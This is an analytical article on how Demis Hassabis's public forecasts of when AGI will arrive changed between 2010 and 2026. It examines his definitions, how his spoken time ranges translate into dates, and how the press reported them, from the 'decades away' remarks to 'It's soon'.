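# How Demis Hassabis's public forecasts of AGI changed, 2010 to 2026

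## Who is Demis Hassabis, and what is he forecasting?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. He says he has worked all his life towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and interviewers regularly ask him when it will arrive. In 2016 he said that human-level general AI was "decades away". In March 2025 he told reporters in London that the field would start moving towards AGI "over the next five to 10 years" (Newsio, 2025). In October 2026 his answer was "It's soon." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes this from a Wall Street Journal profile and gives his forecast as two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029.

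People take Hassabis's AGI forecasts seriously because he ran one of the few laboratories trying to build it, and because that laboratory has produced major results. Its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold 2 solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology in 2020 by predicting the shapes of proteins. He has also tended to sound more cautious than his rivals, so people notice when he shortens his forecasts. When TIME profiled him in 2025, it called his forecast of five to ten years "rather pessimistic" by the industry's standards. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, was then predicting AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come as early as 2026. But success at Go and protein folding doesn't show that Hassabis can predict when AGI will arrive, and as the head of an AI laboratory he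 has a commercial interest in the subject.

### His posts, and when he held them

Hassabis held several jobs over the period in which he spoke about AGI, from 2010 to 2026. To understand why he gave a particular date, readers need to know which job he had at the time.

For the first four years he ran an independent start-up. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP. Google already had its own AI research group, Google Brain, and kept the two separate until April 2023, when it merged them as Google DeepMind and made Hassabis chief executive. Google's announcement put him in charge of its most capable general AI systems and tied that research to its next generation of products. From then on he was responsible for Google's main AI models, soon named Gemini, as well as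 long-term scientific research.

On 9 October 2024, Google DeepMind announced that Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The prize was unrelated to Hassabis's AGI forecasts, but it gave him a larger audience for them.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), the notes to staff that Google published that day, announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of CEO, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind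 CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

Hassabis therefore made his October 2026 forecast after he had stopped being DeepMind's chief executive. Some of the press missed this. A Chinese report of 22 October, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives his old title. He still works for the company that sells Gemini and advises the people who build it. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had already been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally", and the new post gives him more time for that.

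### What he means by AGI

A forecast date for AGI means little without a definition of AGI. Hassabis told James Manyika, a senior Google colleague, that AGI is "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him stressing "all" in another interview: "And I mean all."

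He measures AGI against the human mind because the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the scientific method and built jets and telescopes. He thinks nobody could be sure a system was fully general until it could do everything the human mind can. That includes what the best scientists and artists have done, so his standard is well above what an average person can do. For this reason he proposes the Einstein test, in which a system must derive Einstein's physics from what people knew before him.

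He also wants an AGI to be consistent. A model that solves Olympiad mathematics but fails an elementary problem because someone reworded it does not qualify, however good its average score. Before declaring success, he would want several clear cases of real invention and an exhaustive search for weaknesses. Because that standard of proof is high, a system could meet the definition before anyone could show that it does, and his forecasts rarely make clear which of the two dates he means.

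Others define AGI less strictly. A common commercial standard requires only that a system do most paid work as well as people do. A system could meet that standard without ever proposing a new theory, since most jobs don't require one. Amodei's formula, which Kanchwala reports from remarks at Davos in January 2025, is AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This is closer to Hassabis's definition, but each "almost" allows the kind of gap that his definition rules out. Two people could agree on every technical question and still forecast dates years apart because one uses a stricter definition. This may explain some of the difference between Hassabis's forecasts and those of his rivals in 2025.

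Reporters also use their own definitions of AGI. Newsio defines it as AI "as smart or smarter than humans". SAN's *AI matching human intelligence ‘five to ten years away’* defines it as systems that can perform all human tasks, which, read literally, includes physical work. Hassabis's definition covers cognitive abilities and does not explicitly require a body.

Superintelligence means a system far beyond the best human minds. SAN reports that Hassabis expects it to follow AGI after an uncertain interval. His forecasts of five to ten years, and later two to three, are only for AGI.

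### How to read a spoken forecast

When Hassabis says AGI is "five to ten years" away, he gives a *stated interval*, measured from the day he is speaking. Adding it to that day gives the *implied date*. In March 2025, "five to ten years" meant 2030 to 2035. If he repeats the same words in March 2026, they mean 2031 to 2036, so the implied date is a year later. To keep his original dates, he would have to say "four to nine years", which people don't normally say.

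A shrinking interval doesn't prove that a forecaster has changed his mind, because even if his expected date stays fixed, the number of years left falls every year. Only a change in the implied date counts as an *update*. Small updates are hard to detect because people speak in round figures. "Three to five" and "five to ten" are stock phrases, and few common phrases fall between them, so a speaker whose private estimate shifts by a few months may give the same range for two years and then appear to jump.

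A range like "five to ten years" also doesn't give the *median*, the date by which Hassabis thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The ends of the range could be the earliest and latest dates he finds plausible, or they could mark only the most likely period, with considerable probability on either side. He seldom states a median, but he sometimes says which end he leans towards, as when he told an interviewer "five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that", as quoted by PC Gamer. Leaning this way moves the median towards the near end without changing the range, so he could update his forecast without any headline showing it.

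In April 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis said AGI was very likely within the next five years. This is a shorter forecast than the similar-sounding "AGI is five years away", which is most naturally read as a median, with even odds of AGI by April 2031. "Very likely" puts the odds by that date well above even, so the median must be earlier.

How much sooner depends on the shape of the forecast. Suppose "very likely" means 80%, a figure chosen here for the arithmetic and not one of his. If the chance of arrival is the same in every year that AGI has not yet come, call it p, then

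(1 − p)^5 = 0.2

and p is about 0.28. The cumulative chance then passes one half after a little over two years, in the middle of 2028. If most of the 80% falls in the fifth year instead, the median is in late 2030. One remark thus fits medians more than two years apart, and a newspaper could print either as "AGI within five years".

His most explicit number is similarly hard to interpret. In June 2025, WIRED's interviewer suggested that AGI was five years away. Hassabis replied, in the transcript of The Big Interview, that "in the next five to 10 years" there was "maybe 50% chance" of it. If he meant a 50% chance by the end of that window, his median forecast was 2035. He may instead have meant that his median fell somewhere between 2030 and 2035. His words allow both readings, though the second is perhaps more natural. Fortune (2025) replaced the 50% with "possibly" in its account of the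 interview.

### Interviews as evidence

Nearly everything on record about Hassabis's AGI timeline comes from his spoken answers on podcasts and on stage, his remarks at press briefings, and other people's summaries of them. A forecast can change each time someone restates it.

Several outlets quoted the same sentence from Hassabis's briefing of 17 March 2025, but their headlines made him sound far more certain than he was. He said that over five to ten years many of the missing capabilities would come to the fore and "we'll start moving towards what we call artificial general intelligence". Taken literally, this forecasts progress towards AGI in that period, not its arrival. In the CNBC report reposted by Newsio, AGI "will start to emerge" in that time, but the headline was firmer, with AI matching humans at any task within five to ten years. The firmest version came from Fortune. *Google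 DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years before* (Burleigh, 2025) quoted him accurately, but its headline treated the near end of his range as a deadline and changed matching humans to outsmarting them.

Hassabis's forecasts probably depend partly on how he is asked. In January 2025 Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology podcast, asked him whether AGI was "a couple years" off. Hassabis said it was "probably three to five years away", which implies 2028 to 2030. Two months later, at the London briefing, his range was 2030 to 2035, which overlaps with the first only at 2030. He may have grown more doubtful in between, but it seems likelier that the phrase "a couple years" made his January estimate earlier, since people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just heard. Harry Stebbings, in a podcast transcript at Versolexis, likewise reminded him before he could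 answer that prominent figures were naming 2026 or 2027. The difference between the January and March ranges, two years at the near end and five at the far end, gives a rough idea of how much his forecast can vary without any news to change it. A single remark that differs from the others by less than that is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

Print interviews are also edited. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* carries the usual notice that the text is "condensed and edited for clarity", and such editing can easily remove a "maybe" or a "probably". Full recordings and transcripts, even clumsy ones, are better for this purpose because they keep the hedges and what the host said.

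Sources also disagree about the numbers. Kanchwala puts Hassabis's forecast from earlier in 2026 at three to five years, but notes that other outlets cite longer windows from his appearances at Davos and at a February summit in India, and calls the exact trajectory "disputed". The October 2026 figure of two to three years is the reporters' paraphrase. Hassabis's quoted words are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which show that he was moving his date closer but not by how much.

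Lastly, Hassabis openly chooses his words with an audience in mind. In May 2026 he told a Google conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", a supposed point at which AI transforms the world faster than anyone can foresee. He later explained in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that some of his terms were deliberately "a little bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. This is *framing*, a change of wording or emphasis that need not reflect any change in what the speaker expects. He admitted this only about his vocabulary, and in the same conversation he still expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility.

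## What did he say before ChatGPT?

Hassabis's wording about AGI had already changed before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2015 and 2016, mostly while talking about the dangers of AI, he described AGI as "decades" or "many decades" away. In March 2022, when an interviewer asked him to bet on a date, he answered that he wouldn't be very surprised to see AGI within "the next decade or two". If this change in wording reflects a shorter forecast, ChatGPT cannot be the whole reason for it.

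### The Singularity Summit, August 2010

Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. His talk was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for The Economist's magazine 1843, describes the talk in detail, but its account includes no predicted date for AGI.

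Hassabis had a reason to offer an early date. He wanted money from Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference, and Thiel had told the previous year's audience that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. (Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.) But by Hodson's account Hassabis spent the talk on method. He proposed borrowing the brain's general ways of processing information, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep and learns from them. He rejected writing down all the rules of thought by hand, and he also rejected copying the brain's physical wiring, which he thought was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by studying a computer's transistors.

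Two days before the talk, Hassabis gave a number in a Skype interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He said we were "at least 50 years away from doing AGI with that kind of methodology." He meant whole-brain emulation, the copying of the brain's wiring, and the interviewer named IBM's SyNAPSE and the Swiss Blue Brain project as examples. Without its last five words, the quotation would misleadingly read as a forecast of AGI in 2060 or later. He was arguing for his own approach, which he presumably expected to be quicker, though he didn't say by how much.

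### 2015: "many decades away"

His next remarks that can be dated come from 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind. The company had just shown a program that taught itself to play old Atari games using only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. Journalists and lecture audiences wanted to know what such programs would lead to and whether to be afraid.

In 2015, Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year, asked "What do you think about machines that think?" Hassabis and his two co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, answered in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015). They noted that some people now believed human-level AI "might be just around the corner", and replied, "It's not." They thought the remaining technical problems could be overcome, but that this would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of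 computing power.

If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the essay puts human-level AI between about 2035 and 2045. "A generation of researchers" can also mean a group of people rather than a length of time. But the founders added that their answer would disappoint the most optimistic observers and give the field time to work on safety. Both remarks make more sense if the founders meant a length of time.

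He gave longer timescales in speech. At a news conference about the Atari work, apparently in early 2015, he said that DeepMind was "many, many decades away" from "any kind of technology that we need to worry about", according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. He was talking about danger and didn't mention AGI. It seems unwise to take the remark literally, since he was reassuring reporters and also said it was good to start the conversation now. A literal reading would put AGI even later, because a system might be worth worrying about long before it could match the whole human mind.

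WIRED UK's July 2015 article on DeepMind mentioned a "20-year roadmap" and reported three forecasts from Hassabis, each about a particular ability rather than AGI. Machines would "start being creative in 20 years", an "AI scientist" was ten or more years away, and a machine that could write a novel or make a film was "many decades away". The last forecast implies that AGI was also at least many decades away, because an AGI in his sense would be able to write a good novel.

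He used the same phrase about AGI itself on 21 October 2015, in a recorded conversation with Dario De Toffoli, an old rival from games tournaments. Years before, De Toffoli had jokingly asked Hassabis whether he was going to build the androids from *Blade Runner*, and Hassabis had answered in earnest, "Yes, something like that!" Now De Toffoli asked how far along he was "in this quest", and Hassabis replied, "It's many decades away, the full thing" (De Toffoli, 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*).

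This exchange is better evidence of what he believed than the news conference, because De Toffoli was a friend who wasn't frightened of AI and had asked about progress. Hassabis did know he was being recorded, because he had asked about the recorder earlier in the conversation. When he put "the full thing" many decades away, he already knew that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil earlier that month. The result would make DeepMind world-famous, but the company kept it quiet until January, and Hassabis only hinted to De Toffoli at "quite a big surprise" to come in Go.

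Two weeks later, on 4 November, Hassabis lectured at the British Museum to an audience that included many people from television. Bell (2015) reported the event for the Royal Television Society in *Will smart machines out-create us?* While talking about ethics, Hassabis brought up the timing of AGI himself. He said human-level general AI "is many decades away", but "I think we should start the debate now". A questioner then raised the fears of Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC the year before that AI "could spell the end of the human race". Hassabis answered that the real problems were "much more prosaic at the moment" and that people got carried away with science-fiction scenarios "many decades away".

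The television people also wanted to know about their jobs. He said most were safe for a long time, and he didn't expect a computer to direct films as well as Ridley Scott any time soon, "if ever". That fits what he had told WIRED about novels and films. His only short-term forecast of the evening was that software for recommending programmes to viewers would be much better in "four or five years".

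### February 2016: "decades away"

Hassabis made his best-known early forecast in a February 2016 profile in the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. In a passage about public fear of AI, he said, "We're still decades away from anything like human-level general intelligence," and added, "We're on the first rung of the ladder." The profile also contains the words "many decades off", but those are the journalist's and should not count as a second forecast from Hassabis.

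He repeated the point on 24 February in Oxford, where he gave the university's Strachey Lecture in computer science. In a short passage on ethics at the end, Hassabis (2016) said that although human-level AGI "is decades away, we should start the debate now". He had said almost exactly this at the British Museum sixteen weeks before, and it was evidently a line he kept ready for public talks. His main point seems to have been that people should discuss the ethics of AI early, and he mentioned that AGI was far off only as a concession.

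The only difference is that the Oxford version omits "many". AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui probably doesn't explain the change. DeepMind published the result between the two lectures, and Hassabis told the Oxford audience that it had come about a decade earlier than many experts expected, but he had already known it for about a month when he said "many decades" at the British Museum. He may have been encouraged by AlphaGo's further progress as it prepared for its March match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It is at least as likely that he was repeating a familiar sentence and left out a word.

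AlphaGo's breakthrough came ten years ahead of schedule but changed his AGI forecast little. In the same lecture he explained why he didn't regard skill at one game as intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, yet it couldn't play noughts and crosses unless somebody reprogrammed it from scratch. AlphaGo was an advance because it had learned by methods that would work on other problems. But he thought those methods still needed memory and "other advances" before they would amount to full intelligence, so AlphaGo's early success hadn't shortened the work that remained.

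The headline "DeepMind CEO: General AI is still decades away", published by Android Authority in December 2016, is about Suleyman, not Hassabis. The site wrongly called Suleyman the chief executive. It summarized his view as general AI being "at least a couple of decades away", which meant 2036 at the earliest. That is a journalist's wording and may not be his, so it is weak evidence of what people at DeepMind meant by "decades".

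### Six years without a date

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and the number of interviews with Hassabis rose sharply. Byford, of the technology news site The Verge, interviewed him the morning after the first game for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Asked when people would notice better AI on their phones, Hassabis said he expected small improvements in two to three years and "a big step change" in perhaps five or more. Byford later asked how humans, robots and AIs would live together in the more distant future. Hassabis talked about science rather than AGI, and described AI assistants that would do researchers' "drudgery work" and might one day help to find a new particle. Byford didn't ask for an AGI date, and Hassabis didn't volunteer one.

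The next statement that bears on timing appeared in The Times Magazine in December 2018. By then DeepMind had built AlphaZero, a single program that could teach itself Go or chess from the rules alone, and had won a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, wrote that Hassabis thought AI could "in the medium term" learn to form hypotheses and design experiments as a scientist does, and then "make a major breakthrough at the Nobel prize level of challenge". The words about the Nobel prize are Hassabis's own, but "in the medium term" is Whipple's paraphrase and is too vague to convert into a year.

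In 2015 he had said an "AI scientist" was ten or more years away. "The medium term" could well mean that long too, so the two remarks don't show that his forecast had changed.

These interviews contain no clear AGI forecast from him between the Oxford lecture of February 2016 and the spring of 2022. He gave other long interviews in that period, including one to Ford for the 2018 book Architects of Intelligence and one to the mathematician Hannah Fry in September 2019 for DeepMind's extended podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*. He may have given a shorter timeline in one of these or in another conversation. It is therefore uncertain when he stopped saying "decades", except that it was no later than his answer of March 2022.

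### March 2022: "the next decade or two"

On 15 March 2022, Google DeepMind released *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, the final episode of the podcast's second series, in which Fry interviewed him again. She asked whether he ever imagined the day he would leave the office thinking that AGI had arrived. He said he had dreamed about it for a very long time, though he expected progress to be gradual until the technology crossed some threshold. Then she asked him, as a betting man, when that day would come.

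He called progress so far "pretty phenomenal" and said AGI was "coming relatively soon", adding, "I wouldn't be super surprised if it were in the next decade or two." Counted from the release date, that means by 2032 or 2042. Fry took him to mean two decades. She later referred to "this sort of 20-year prediction", and he didn't correct her.

A person might not be "super surprised" by something that had only a one-in-three chance of happening, so that sentence alone would allow a median forecast well after 2042. But he had just said, without that hedge, that AGI was coming relatively soon. Together, the two statements suggest that he thought AGI more likely than not within twenty years, though he gave no probability. He also told Fry that he did not write down his predictions and check them afterwards, as Legg did. "I am not as methodical as Shane," he said.

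Legg gave a more exact forecast in an episode released a month earlier. *DeepMind* (2022), a forum post of excerpts from the series, quotes him as having "always felt" that there was a 50-50 chance of AGI somewhere around 2030. He still thought this reasonable, but added that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might take three. Hassabis's answer is compatible with Legg's but vaguer and, if anything, puts AGI later.

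A few minutes before the bet, Fry had put to Hassabis the complaint of some researchers that AGI is a distraction from building useful systems. He defended it as a long-term research goal and said, "It's not going to happen anytime soon." So in one interview he said both that AGI would not come "anytime soon" and that it would come "relatively soon". The two remarks may be consistent, since fifteen years is a long time for a company but a short time for a technology that might change everything. But if only the first had survived, his forecast would appear not to have changed since 2016, so his earlier statements need to be read with caution. In 2015 and 2016 he was usually talking about ethics or answering somebody's fears, and both subjects give a speaker reason to stress how far away AGI is. Fry simply asked for a date, so some of the difference between "decades" and "a decade or two"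 probably comes from the question.

His standard for AGI may also have been a little lower that day. He defined it for Fry as a system that can do "a wide variety of cognitive tasks to a human level", which is easier than doing all of them. But the signs of AGI he said he was watching for were demanding, such as a new scientific theory that turned out to be right, or a problem the system had chosen for itself.

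Hassabis shortened his public forecast while he still thought poorly of language models, the kind of system ChatGPT would make famous. He did not say which progress he had found phenomenal, but it does not seem to have been progress in language models. DeepMind had a large one of its own by then, and he enjoyed trying to break it at three in the morning. He would tell it that Alice had thrown a ball over a wall and Bob had gone to fetch it, and then ask who had the ball. It sometimes answered Alice. "I don't think it really knows anything to be honest," he told Fry, and he agreed when she suggested "a clever parrot."

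He sounded similar in July 2022, when he described three levels of creativity to the podcaster Lex Fridman. At the first level, a program that has seen millions of cats can produce an average one. At the second, AlphaGo could go beyond its examples and find moves that no human had played. The third was inventing a game as good as Go, which no program could do. He said AI was not yet capable of "true invention" but that "one day AI could" be, without giving a year (Fridman, *Demis Hassabis*).

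### How far had the date moved?

Six of his statements from these years are forecasts of AGI through the approach he was actually pursuing. In the implied dates below, "decades" means at least two decades and "many decades" means at least three, though he may have meant more.

| Date | Setting | His words | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Edge essay by Hassabis and colleagues | "a generation of talented researchers" | about 2035 to 2045 |
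| 21 October 2015 | Chat with De Toffoli | "many decades away, the full thing" | 2045 or later |
| 4 November 2015 | British Museum lecture, reported by Bell | "many decades away" | 2045 or later |
| February 2016 | Observer profile | "still decades away" | 2036 or later |
| 24 February 2016 | Oxford lecture by Hassabis | "decades away" | 2036 or later |
| 15 March 2022 | Podcast interview, Google DeepMind | "in the next decade or two" | by 2032 or 2042 |

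The 2022 forecast is at least three years earlier than the two from the autumn of 2015 on any reasonable reading, since even its latest date, 2042, falls before 2045. The evidence that his forecast changed after February 2016 is weaker. "Decades away", from 2016, sets an earliest date and "in the next decade or two", from 2022, sets a latest one. Both allow for AGI between 2036 and 2042, so he could have privately expected it in 2040 both times. The Edge essay, the only one of the six forecasts that he wrote down, is even closer to what he told Fry.

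Hassabis had certainly changed how he talked about AGI before ChatGPT appeared, and he had probably brought his date forward as well, though by how much depends on what he had meant by "many". The evidence is limited. Of fifteen remarks about timing between 2010 and November 2022, only these six are forecasts of AGI by his own methods. One concerns brain emulation, and two concern dangerous or science-fiction technology. The other six are about narrower abilities: creativity, scientific research (twice), novels and films, programme recommendations and phone assistants. Five of the six AGI forecasts date from 2015 and early 2016, so the only one from the following six years is a single answer on a podcast.

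## What did he say from 2023 to 2025?

After ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis gave dates for AGI much more often. In March 2022 he had told Hannah Fry that it might come in "the next decade or two". From May 2023 to the end of 2025, none of his forecasts ran beyond ten years. The lower end of his range varied much more than the upper end. In 2025 he also began to attach a probability of about 50% to his forecasts.

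### 2023: "just a few years, maybe within a decade"

TIME published a long profile of Hassabis, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, on 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo, who interviewed him for it, later wrote in TIME that they had spoken in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. In the profile, Hassabis called AGI "epoch-defining" and urged his competitors to be more careful. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines republished the article's long opening, and a forum post, *Linkpost TIME article DeepMind's CEO helped take AI*, quotes later passages. Neither contains a date for AGI.

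The profile does show that he had changed his mind about danger, or at least how he talked about it. Early in 2015 he told reporters that DeepMind was "many, many decades away" from any technology worth worrying about. By TIME's account, he now thought AI was "on the cusp" of being able to make tools that could badly damage human civilization. Some of the difference comes from his purpose, since he was calming people in 2015 and warning them in 2022. His warning was also about tools, which can be dangerous without being AGI.

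He gave his first dated forecast of the period on 2 May 2023, at the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival. Google had put him in charge of its merged AI laboratories the month before. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reports that he called recent progress "pretty incredible" and saw no reason for it to slow down. "I think it may even accelerate," he said, adding that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away." If "a few" means three, that gives a range of 2026 to 2033.

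Hassabis extrapolated from the speed of recent progress. That supports an earlier date than he would have given before he saw the progress, but it can't determine the date, which also depends on how much work remains. In the quotation, he also doesn't specify what was a few years away. Bove took it to be AGI, probably rightly. But Hassabis had just predicted "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", and such systems could fall well short of the whole human mind. He may have been thinking partly of them when he gave the near end of his range.

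The latest date in his forecast range is easier to compare with his earlier forecast. It moved from 2042 in March 2022 to 2033 fourteen months later. The passage of time explains none of this change, since an unchanged forecast would still have given 2042.

### 2024: "I wouldn't be surprised"

In February 2024, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis for his AGI timeline and mentioned that Shane Legg's was 2028. Hassabis said he didn't have "prescribed specific numbers" because there were so many unknowns and human ingenuity kept producing surprises. But he said DeepMind was on track with its 20-year plan, and added, "I wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade."

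On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Hassabis gave a forecast that runs to early 2034. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, thought Hassabis was dodging the question while implying 2030, but that year comes from the plan.

This sentence has the same structure as the one he gave Fry in 2022, when he said he "wouldn't be super surprised" by AGI in "the next decade or two". In 2024 he dropped both "super" and "or two", and each omission makes the forecast stronger. The two sentences are better evidence of an update than most pairs of his remarks, since the hedge is nearly the same and both interviewers simply wanted to know when. However, "AGI-like systems" is a looser target than AGI, which weakens the forecast, and he may have chosen the phrase for that reason.

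Hassabis also hinted at an earliest date. When Patel asked what would make him comfortable developing a model that might rapidly improve itself, he said researchers needed to devise better tests "in the next few years, in the time before those systems start arriving". He evidently didn't expect such systems for a few years, so his window was very roughly 2027 to 2034, close to what he had said at the festival.

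He gave much the same answer elsewhere, as he had repeated "decades away" in 2015 and 2016. According to Shortform's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis* (2024), he told the podcast Hard Fork that same month that AGI within a decade "or even sooner" would not surprise him. The quoted words come from Shortform's summary and may not be his. According to a listener's notes on Google DeepMind's podcast, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he said that year that he would not be surprised if AGI came "in the next decade".

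Axios interviewed Hassabis in October 2024, shortly after he won the Nobel Prize, but the published article, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, contained no forecast. He said that AI could already transform drug discovery and that "we don't have to wait" for AGI. He also said AI was perhaps "overhyped in the near term" but "still massively underrated in the long term". He had been saying this since at least August, and it means his forecasts will sound cautious or bold depending on whether he is talking about the next two years or the next ten.

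### January to April 2025: three years, five years, ten years

In the first three months of 2025, Hassabis gave three different estimates of the time until AGI, each at least as long as the one before.

The first is in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), a lightly edited transcript that Big Technology published on 23 January. It confirms that Hassabis said "probably three to five years away", which points to 2028 to 2030. Kantrowitz's prompt of "a couple years" can't have pulled the answer down very far. At most a few minutes earlier, in reply to an open question about how long AGI would take, Hassabis had said it was "still probably a handful of years away", which means about five. Kantrowitz also reports that Hassabis didn't expect any laboratory to reach AGI in 2025.

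On 9 February he spoke at a Google event in Paris, on the eve of an international AI summit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed investors with a model that it said was very cheap to train, and Hassabis called the excitement about it "exaggerated a little bit". On AGI he said, "maybe we are only, you know, perhaps 5 years or something away", and added that society needed to get ready. NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*, which carries CNBC's text, put the forecast under the heading "AGI 5 years away", leaving out his "maybe", "perhaps" and "or something".

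At the London briefing on 17 March, Hassabis said the field would start to "move towards" AGI over the next five to ten years. ITPro's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says AI isn't a 'silver bullet'* reports that Google Cloud was presenting its services to British business, and that Hassabis wanted to clarify a remark about hype from his visit to Paris. He said he had meant that AI would not be a "silver bullet" for everything in the next couple of years. "I think we're still quite a few years away from something like AGI happening," he said. He was therefore trying to lower expectations when he gave the longer range.

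All three answers, given within eight weeks, include five years. It is the top of the January range, the February estimate itself and the bottom of the March range. Hassabis could have given all three while privately expecting AGI in about 2030. That seems more likely than a real change of mind, because he offered no new reason for delay.

The reports of the March briefing also show that quotations can be unreliable. In the CNBC text at Newsio, Hassabis calls today's systems "very passive". ITPro has "very impressive", which makes much better sense before "but there's still a lot of things they can't do". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* quotes him defining AGI by all the "complicated" capabilities of humans, where ITPro has "cognitive". The reporters give the same numbers.

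In April he gave the same range to the American television programme 60 Minutes. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* paraphrases him as predicting AGI in "just five to 10 years". When the programme asked him about 2030, he said that by then we would have a system that "really understands everything around you", as quoted by 9to5Google. This could equally describe an AGI or a very good digital assistant, which Google was then trying to build.

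He gave TIME a more informative answer that month. "Maybe we're five to 10 years out," he said. "Some people say shorter. I wouldn't be surprised. It's like a probability distribution." He was therefore putting some probability on AGI arriving before 2030.

Perrigo then started to ask about Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's forecasts, and Hassabis finished the question for him with "Ultra-short, right?" He attributed part of the difference between their forecasts and his to definitions of AGI, which he said some people had watered down for reasons that included raising money. He said his own standard hadn't changed. He was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, but said an AGI would also have to come up with questions as interesting as those. He was more willing to give an early date for a narrower ability,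 and thought an automated researcher that could contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away".

### A 50% chance, but by when?

Hassabis first put a probability on his AGI forecast in WIRED's interview *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI*, released on 3 June 2025. The journalist Steven Levy observed that DeepMind was about fifteen years into a 20-year mission and concluded that AGI must be five years away. Hassabis agreed that the company was "dead on track" but said that "in the next five to 10 years, that would be maybe 50% chance".

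His median could thus have been 2035 or a date between 2030 and 2035, and the choice between these readings makes a large difference to the chance of AGI by 2030. Suppose again that the chance is the same in every year that AGI has not yet come. Then a 50% chance within ten years gives, within five,

1 − 0.5^(5/10) ≈ 0.29

or 29%. If the median came at the very start of his window instead, the chance by 2030 would be 50%, and by 2035 it would be

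1 − 0.5^(10/5) = 0.75

or 75%. Hassabis would sound like a moderate sceptic about 2030 on one reading and an even bettor on the other.

Burleigh (2025) covered Levy's interview with Hassabis for Fortune under the headline *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, which gave no probability and no upper end to the range. The article also wrongly reported that Hassabis expected us to "colonize the galaxy" in 2030. Levy had asked him to imagine the world in 20 or 30 years, and Hassabis replied that such travel would begin "in the next 20, 30 years if the next period goes well", which means 2045 to 2055. He expected AGI to take "maybe another decade plus" to have its full effect on factories and other parts of the physical world.

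He was clearer in July, when Lex Fridman interviewed him for a second time. Fridman said, "You've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030." Hassabis corrected him, putting it at "sort of 50% chance" within five years, "so by 2030 let's say," which makes 2030 his median. Fridman warns in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* that the transcript may contain errors, but the interval and the year in this answer agree. This is the only statement from these three years that gives both a probability and a single date.

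Fridman had supplied the year, so Hassabis might have accepted 2031 or 2032 just as readily. But Fridman had also credited him with a flat prediction, and Hassabis reduced it to a 50% chance.

In the same conversation, Hassabis told Fridman that he would test a candidate AGI on tens of thousands of tasks and perhaps give a few hundred leading experts "a month or two" to look for flaws. If testing takes only months, a forecast measured in years changes little whether he is predicting when AGI will arrive or when it will be proven.

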